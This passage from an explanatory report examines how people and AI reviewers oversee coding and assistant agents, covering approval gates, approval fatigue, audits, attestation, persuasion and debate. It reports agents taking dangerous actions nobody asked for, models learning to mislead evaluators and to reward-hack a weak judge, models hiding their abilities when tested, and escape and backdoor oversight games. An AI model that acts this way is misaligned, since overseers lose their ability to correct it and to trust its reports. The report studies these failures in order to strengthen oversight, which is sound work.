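This ties consent to the content of a proposal, but circumstances can change while the proposal stays the same. A colleague might add a week's work to one of the old branches after the programmer approves the deletion but before it happens. The Dutch strike in Mosul had the same problem, since the target file hadn't changed but different people were in the building. A gate can guard against this by putting a time limit on approval or repeating the check just before the action. In the deletion example, the software could list the branches' latest changes again and ask for new approval if anything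 differs.

The programmer can also withdraw consent while the agent is working. If she writes "don't push" (send changes to the server), Claude Code's reviewer blocks such actions even where the default rules allow them. The ban lasts until she lifts it, and the agent can't decide for itself that a condition she set has been met. But the reviewer reads the ban from the conversation each time, so in a long session the ban may be lost if the software shortens old messages to save space. Anthropic recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that must hold, because the software checks that rule directly.

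Withdrawing consent partway through a task doesn't undo the actions already taken. If the programmer stops the deletion after six branches, those six are gone. Bengio and colleagues therefore want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and they cite a proposal from Google Cloud to group those actions into bundles that someone can undo as a unit. When an action can be reversed, a late refusal works nearly as well as an early one. When it can't, the overseer's last chance to refuse comes just before the action, so the approval request should come then.

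### Who can switch the gate off

An approval gate is weakest when it is only part of the agent's own instructions, because an agent told to "ask before deleting anything" may misread or forget the instruction. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the points where a person must approve into the specification of the whole application and having separate software enforce them, so that the limits don't depend on any agent following instructions. The AI reviewers in Claude Code and Codex follow the same principle, since the surrounding software holds the action back until the reviewer answers.

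The owner of a gate outside the agent can still change it. A programmer can start Claude Code in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Anthropic warns users to do this only on isolated machines where the agent can't do damage, but as of June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began in this mode. The company presents this as a reason for auto mode, since it expects people to remove gates they find too tiresome. Auto mode's AI reviewer interrupts them less, so it may keep some check in place in more sessions than a stricter gate would.

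Employers can take away a user's choice of approval settings. Zhou and colleagues describe agent software with settings at the level of the user, the project and the organisation, where a project can't override the organisation's limits. An administrator of Claude Code can disable either auto mode or the mode that skips checks, or both. A Codex administrator can limit who or what may act as reviewer. OpenAI uses the Codex controls on its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes the company's settings, which require the agent to stay in its sandbox and to get approval before it contacts an unfamiliar website.

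None of this helps an overseer outside the organisation. Suppose the programmer's client wants to approve every change to its website, but the programmer's company runs the agent. The client can't see whether the company left the gate on. It can instead put the gate on something it owns, such as the server that holds the website's code, and set that server to reject any change the client hasn't approved, whatever the agent's settings. The Thor missile's second key worked on the same principle.

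### The record, and asking less often

Bengio and colleagues find that the main agent platforms share a pattern. The agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person structured information about it, and resumes only after the person makes an explicit decision, which the system records. The record also needs protection from the agent, so Claude Code's reviewer blocks the agent by default from altering its own session transcripts. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviewer's work, so a user can study past requests before changing the policy.

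These records show who approved what, but the overseer also needs to know how the approved commands turned out. If the programmer later checked a random sample of 300 approved commands and found none harmful, she could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of all approved commands were harmful, assuming she can recognise the harm afterwards. She could use this estimate of the risk remaining after review, which the gate itself can't supply, to judge whether she could safely ask for fewer approvals.

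The Singapore Consensus report also recommends that developers loosen approval requirements as agents show that they are reliable, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Its principle on human oversight states that people can't approve every action of a long-running agent, and it lists approval of single actions, live monitoring, review in batches and help from AI as legitimate forms of oversight. The report is not binding, and it draws on what developers told its contributors about their own practice.

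Claude Code's history only partly fits this principle. Auto mode began as an optional preview, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended for isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and it later became the default for interactive sessions on all of them. Anthropic based the change on tests that included a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the AI reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. These results are evidence of performance, though Anthropic gathered much of that evidence on its own product. But a new user's first session now starts in auto mode, before the agent has any record with the user's code or company servers.

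Claude Code sessions start in manual mode, rather than the usual default, where an employer has applied its settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. Codex sent approval requests to the user by default as of May 2026. An August release added an option to send them to the AI reviewer when starting a session (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode's reviewer blocks such changes by default, but it can allow one if it judges that the user has authorised it. A programmer who wants to see every such change has to add a rule that always prompts for approval.

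## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes personally, which assumes that they notice bad commands. Usage records can't show whether they do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for a single action, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, because most are harmless. To measure how often people catch harmful commands, researchers have to show reviewers commands known to be harmful and record their answers.

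### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic commissioned such an experiment and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also had its AI reviewer assess the same commands.

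The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI reviewer blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester approved. It allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the AI reviewer and the human tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the AI reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). Most of the commands they refused would have been blocked anyway, so they added little protection against the AI reviewer's mistakes.

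That small gain may not justify a second check. With the programmer's earlier costs in the gate formula, her second check would prevent about 3 cents of damage per command and cost about 40 cents in reading time and wrong refusals. It would save money only if a harmful command did about $7,000 of damage or more.

The result would be much worse if the AI reviewer could only raise an alarm and the person made the decision. A dangerous command would then be blocked only if both rejected it, which happened 137 times, or 13%. The testers saw no alarms, and a person who sees one may check more carefully. But that person would have to check far more carefully to make up for the 800 commands that would no longer be blocked.

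### Testers with nothing at stake

The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake had no consequences for them. A programmer protecting her own project would probably take more care. In July 2026, during a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, several of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding and failed because people were vigilant.

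Other features of the experiment probably made the testers perform better than people do at work. The command was more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes, and people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated. The net bias could go either way, so 13.6% is only a rough guide to how programmers behave on their own projects.

Another limitation is that the experiment's published results cover only dangerous commands, while the gate formula also needs the rate at which testers refused harmless ones. The 3% refusal rate in ordinary use is a rough substitute, since nearly all of those requests are harmless, but it comes from different people doing different work.

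Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so has an interest in the result, also examined evidence from real use. It looked at sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. A model graded how harmful each action was and whether the user had asked for it. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

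The AI reviewer did worse on harder cases. In March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in its employees' sessions, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) did not mention overwriting the project's history. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the AI reviewer is "arguably a regression".

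The 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so it can't show whether a careful person would have done better than the AI reviewer.

### Approval fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The AI reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The red card holder who receives twelve proposals an hour would reach her fiftieth in a little over four hours.

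This decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Someone who clicks through requests quickly is more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command early on, while they were still fresh.

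Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning some of them off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and 62% had either used the mode that skips nearly all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request contained too little information; for example, it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Some reports involved both.

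Developers who keep approval prompts on describe a similar habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or an outside service (36%).

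Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups may care equally about quality, but they can still read the finished code after it is written, while the effects of a command may never appear in that code.

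Developers who knew about the risks did not approve actions more carefully either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, so the gap probably doesn't mean that knowing more makes people careless.

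These volunteers were describing their own habits, and approving without close review is sometimes reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time, and fatigue. A programmer who skims a request to run tests but stops at a request to delete a database is using her attention well. This becomes a problem when a dangerous request looks like the test command.

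Some users also move from approving actions to watching for trouble, which puts them "on the loop". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching can work when a long task goes wrong gradually, but not when a deletion finishes before anyone can interrupt.

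### When asking more often makes things worse

If people tire, each unnecessary request leaves them less attention for a dangerous one. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, weighted towards hard cases. A model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically and the rest went to a simulated human reviewer, so lowering the threshold increased the number of requests.

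The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. If this reviewer handles all 125 actions, nearly half of them are reviewed at the 20% level.

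Dangerous actions can therefore get through in two ways. With a high threshold, the software lets many of them run without asking. With a low one, the reviewer is tired by the time they arrive. The safest setting lies in between:

| Capacity (reviews before fatigue) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
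|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking for approval of a dangerous action always improves the chance of stopping it, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five, while an action that runs automatically is never caught. But harmless requests that arrive earlier lower that chance by using up the reviewer's attention. A programmer could therefore review dangerous actions better by letting the agent run low-risk commands, such as code formatters, without asking, even if one occasionally caused a problem.

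Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. If attention recovered after a break, or if people stayed alert because they expected trouble, the safest setting would be different. Turan also labelled all the actions, and counted as dangerous both those that should never run and those that needed approval. A good reviewer might therefore have approved some of the actions that got through in the simulation.

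The levels are also too optimistic because the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions when fresh. Turan's software can run an action or ask about it but can't refuse one, so with reviewers like those testers it would let through at least 83% of dangerous actions at any setting. Asking less often preserves the reviewer's attention, but it can't supply missing skill or information.

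*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer, in which the method of supervision affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

### Requests in plain language

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers when they understand what they are approving. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and shopping. The assistant described each action in plain language and gave the amount or recipient. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

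Some participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. Others saw only ten, including all seven unrequested ones, because a model had already approved eight routine ones. The rest set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it. The table shows how often participants approved an unrequested action when the assistant asked.

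| Unrequested action | Asked about every action | Asked after a model's check | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

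Participants who decided on every action refused 60% of the unrequested ones and about 6% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Their task was easier than that of Anthropic's testers in several ways. They could understand a request to read private messages without special training. Seven of the 18 actions warranted questioning, so participants soon learned that the assistant overstepped, and the day was too short to tire anyone much.

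An approval in this experiment isn't always a mistake, since a participant may decide on reflection that a call to the airport is a good idea. The 60% is therefore hard to compare directly with the 13.6%. Still, few people who ask for help with a trip want their assistant to read their private messages, and about a third of the participants who decided on every action allowed it.

The model's check did not make people stricter. Seven of the ten requests it passed on were for actions no one had asked for, yet participants approved slightly more of these actions than people who decided on every request. With groups of 44 and 34 people, so small a difference could be due to chance. The requests also carried no warning, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if they were told why the model had flagged an action.

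The most surprising result was that participants who wrote rules approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Selection explains part of the high approval rate, because people who had banned a category received no requests about it. But even counting banned actions as refusals, this group stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already taken precautions.

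Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't test that explanation. The study was also limited because it simulated the day without touching real accounts, and because Yan recruited some participants later, only for the rules group. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, although the rules group stopped fewer unrequested actions.

### Trusting work that looks finished

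People also approve things because an automated signal suggests that nothing is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automated checks fail in two, and had a hidden error that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

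Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). They missed the other 43 and submitted the code as finished. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned little by asking whether they were sure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Time was therefore a better guide than confidence, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the error.

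More skilled programmers resolved more of the hidden errors. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an organisation that chooses approvers because they use agents a lot may be selecting for the wrong kind of experience.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The effect may not be real, since only six people were in the second group and participants did about equally well overall before and after seeing a visible failure. If it is real, people soon become less careful again when an agent works correctly most of the time.

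Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using a web-browsing agent. In the first study, staff at a large technology company used an ordinary display that listed the agent's steps with summaries. When the task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

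Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried other displays, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

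They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. People usually had a chance to correct the AI. Similarly, in Anthropic's table, letting the person overrule the AI reviewer would have cut detection from 89% to 13%.

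## What can an overseer check when the operator knows more?

An overseer who can test a claim doesn't need to know as much as the operator. Factoring 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 83 times 97. Some of an AI agent's work is also hard to produce but easy to check. The testers who approved dangerous commands, however, had only a line of text to judge.

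Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable if evidence other than the model's own report can show whether the work succeeded, followed the rules and avoided serious side effects. By that standard, a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a more capable general agent that clicks through someone's account. An overseer who can influence which agent the operator uses, or for which tasks, can therefore make her job easier.

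### Splitting a proposal into claims

Suppose a city's transport office must approve a new bus timetable written by a vendor's AI agent, and the vendor keeps its model and data secret. The office can test different claims in the proposal at different times.

| Claim | When she can test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| No driver works more than nine hours | Before approving | Compare the timetable with the rule |
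| Fewer buses will run late | Some months after approving | Compare arrival times with last year's |
| No other timetable would serve night workers better | Probably never | Nobody will run the alternatives |

She should test what she can before approving, because testing works for a single proposal and doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. She can check mathematical proofs, run software tests and repeat calculations. But tests cover only the requirements someone included. The timetable could satisfy every written rule and still leave a hospital's night staff without a bus.

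A claim that can be checked only later is useful if the city can recover from a mistake and will face similar decisions again. If the new timetable makes buses late, the overseer can go back to the old one and trust the vendor's next forecast less. Such a claim doesn't help with a decision that the city makes only once and can't reverse.

Nobody can test the claim about night workers directly, but the overseer can ask the vendor for something narrower. The vendor could run the timetable on two routes for a month, or show that every night shift at the hospital has a bus within twenty minutes. She can withhold approval until the vendor offers a claim she can test, as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior does.

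### Small random checks

The official may not have time to test a claim in full, even if she is able to check it, for example if the timetable contains 2,000 driver shifts and she has an hour. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what a person with limited time can learn from a few random checks of a much more capable system's work. In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has a conflict, checking one randomly chosen requirement out of J exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the system says to defend the schedule.

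If 100 of the 2,000 shifts break the nine-hour rule, 60 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. If only one shift breaks it, the checks will find it 3% of the time. Random checks catch widespread errors much more reliably than isolated ones, so they are better for enforcing a limit on shift length than for finding one hidden payment.

For some problems, a small check can catch even a single error. If the vendor claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, the official can use Freivalds' check. She picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it through the original tables and separately through the claimed answer, and compares the results. A wrong answer gives a mismatch at least half the time, wherever the error is, so five rounds miss it at most once in 32. For two 100-by-100 tables, redoing the calculation would take a million multiplications, while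 each round of checking takes about 10,000.

More checks also give her more chances to make a mistake. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues analyse, one failed check is enough to reject the claim. If she performs each check correctly 99% of the time, a faultless timetable might pass all 60 checks only 55% of the time. In practice she could recheck any shift that seemed to fail.

Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, but language models played the reviewer in their simulations, so the work doesn't show how reliably people carry out such checks. The guarantee also requires that the vendor can't predict which shifts she will choose and that her records of the rules come from another source.

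### Auditing outcomes

When it becomes clear only later whether an action was harmful, the overseer can check how a random sample of past actions turned out. The programmer found no harmful commands in a sample of 300, which put the harmful share below about 1%. If the true share were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 harmless commands would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. In general, if none of n randomly sampled actions failed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

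The more damage a harmful command could do, the larger the sample she needs. With her earlier costs, approving everything unread beats refusing everything if fewer than about 2% of commands are harmful and each does $500 of damage. A sample of about 150 commands with no harmful ones would support that. At $5,000 of damage, the harmful share has to be below about 0.2%, which takes 1,500 clean commands to support. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 actions, she would need 300,000 actions without one, and a disaster might happen before she had observed that many.

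An audit can only count failures that the auditor can see, so a low count is poor reassurance when the method misses most of them. In the US review of strikes with confirmed civilian casualties, aerial footage had missed the casualties in 19 of 21 cases. If footage usually missed casualties at that rate, seeing none in footage of 300 strikes would show only that fewer than about 10% of the strikes had harmed civilians. Those 21 cases may not be typical, however.

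Records can also be accurate and still cover less than they seem to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to set aside 82 because it might have read only part of each page. In 74 of those, the software stopped reading exactly at its size limit. Nobody had tampered with the records, but they described only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out.

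A track record is also useful only if future actions resemble past ones. A timetable that works in July may fail in January, and 300 harmless commands on a test project are weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it has the password to the customer database. The same is true if the operator replaces the model, so after a large change the overseer should start counting again.

The operator and the agent must also behave the same whether or not anyone is auditing. If the official announces that she will audit the airport route, the vendor can take special care over it. She should choose the sample at random, after the actions have happened, from a list the vendor can't edit. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, because such a model might understate its dangerous abilities. A sample of real past work avoids that problem, since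 the agent didn't know which actions anyone would examine. But if the agent behaves badly only when the stakes are unusually high, a sample of ordinary actions probably won't include such a case.

### Checking that the agent hasn't changed

An audit record loses much of its value if the operator can swap the agent without telling anyone. Remote attestation, a technical proof of the model version, can make this harder. When the overseer approves an agent, the operator computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Changing even one number gives a different fingerprint. Later, a processor with a protected area loads the model, computes the fingerprint again and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The overseer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

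Ghanem and Al-Bander rank audit evidence by who could have falsified it. The agent's own account ranks lowest, followed by logs that the provider controls. Logs whose fingerprints are held by an outside witness rank higher because nobody can change them afterwards. Records made inside attested hardware rank highest because they also protect against someone inventing an entry before the witness receives it.

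Attestation shows that the model is the one that was approved, not whether it was any good. A fingerprint of the weights also misses changes to the harness, so the vendor could keep the approved model but instruct it to favour cheaper routes. The fingerprint would have to cover the harness too, and even then the data the agent reads each day could change.

The vendor could also run the approved model on the attested machine but take the timetable from a different model. To prevent this, the machine has to sign each proposal, and the city has to reject unsigned ones. Frequent updates also make checking harder. If the vendor updates its agent every week, the official must either approve a new fingerprint each time or let the vendor run a version she hasn't seen. She could ask for the same tests after each update and look closely only when the results change.

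Ghanem and Al-Bander's ranking assumes that nobody has compromised the hardware. This is a strong assumption when the operator keeps the machine in its own building and the overseer has never seen it. When a small country checks an ally's system, the chip's manufacturer may also be based in the ally's territory.

### Explanations that persuade

None of these checks helps much when the proposal is unfamiliar and the overseer can't test its result before she answers. Her natural response is to ask the agent for an explanation, but in several experiments, AI explanations changed people's minds without making their judgments more accurate.

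*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to steer them. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time if the partner was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 35.4% if the partner was a person paid to persuade them. The model was also slightly better at steering people towards right answers. An overseer would benefit from an agent's persuasiveness if the agent were helpful and honest, but she can't tell from its persuasiveness whether it is.

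Newer models are stronger persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and the listener's sense that the partner had lied was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

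The AI's advantage seemed to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds. Under those limits it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but an overseer approves an action within minutes, before the effect has time to fade. Political opinions differ from factual claims about a command, so these results don't show how often an overseer would approve something harmful. They suggest giving the agent a word limit, since an official can check three claims in five minutes but not 37.

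Explanations can even weaken people's existing judgement about when to rely on an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely on the AI more on average but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Training can have a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to earn human approval, a standard method for chatbots. Training made them better at convincing evaluators who had three to ten minutes, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. An operator that trains its agent on which proposals overseers approve could get the same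 result without intending to.

Feedback helps people resist bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five difficult reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a reliable adviser 67% of the time and an adviser that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the reliable one. An outcome audit therefore also helps the overseer learn when to believe the agent, and she should see its results soon after the decisions, unlike the red card holders in the Mosul strike, who waited years.

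### Critique and debate

A second AI can help by arguing against the proposal with facts that the overseer can check. If the coding agent proposes deleting the branch "old-payments", a critic might point out that it holds twelve changes that exist nowhere else. The programmer may not know whether the deletion is wise, but she can confirm the twelve changes in seconds.

Researchers proposed a fuller version, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides between them. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. Early results depended on what the judge could see. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, because they could point to the relevant passages. In a 2024 study where the judges could see everything, debate did not consistently beat judges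 who answered the question themselves. The red card holder's case is closer to the hidden-text experiments, but the AI arguing against the strike would need access to the ally's files.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

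These gains are smaller than they look. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A judge who is right 58% of the time is a poor safeguard for an irreversible action. When the judges were AI models, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

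*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic and treated its opinion as evidence in itself.

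Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is good news for approval gates, since one critique is short and easy to produce. But the evidence covers only five pairings, and all the tasks had answers that a computer could verify.

Debate can also change what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When trained alone, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training it against a critic kept the judge reliable, though the critic may also learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain the critic.

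### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. AI models played four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to prevent it. The researchers rated ability with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger, using the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

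| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would win half the time, so the debates added almost nothing at this gap, despite Debate's much higher success rate. Random play almost never wins the other games, so a 10% success rate there is a little better than it sounds. Success generally fell as the gap widened, but in Debate it levelled off near 50%.

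Engels and colleagues got the percentages from curves fitted to the game results of models available in early 2025. The models acted as adversaries because they were instructed to, and many of the hidden backdoors would have been obvious to a human reader. The percentages are weak evidence about any particular gate, though they do suggest that a chain of AI overseers can't make up for a large difference in ability on tasks like these.

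### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

A second reviewer helps only when it notices what the first one missed. Suppose an agent and a reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same one 1% of the time. In general, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, and the reviewer adds nothing.

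Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that n reviewers with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8, and no panel exceeds two. One reviewer built from different components can therefore be more useful than a large panel built from the same ones.

Shared components cause much of the correlation. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a model that reviews code written by another model of the same family. The two models have learned from the same data, and without an outside statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became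 more capable. Programs written by people also share failures. In a well-known experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Some cases are hard for both people and models, which may also be why Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its AI reviewer allowed.

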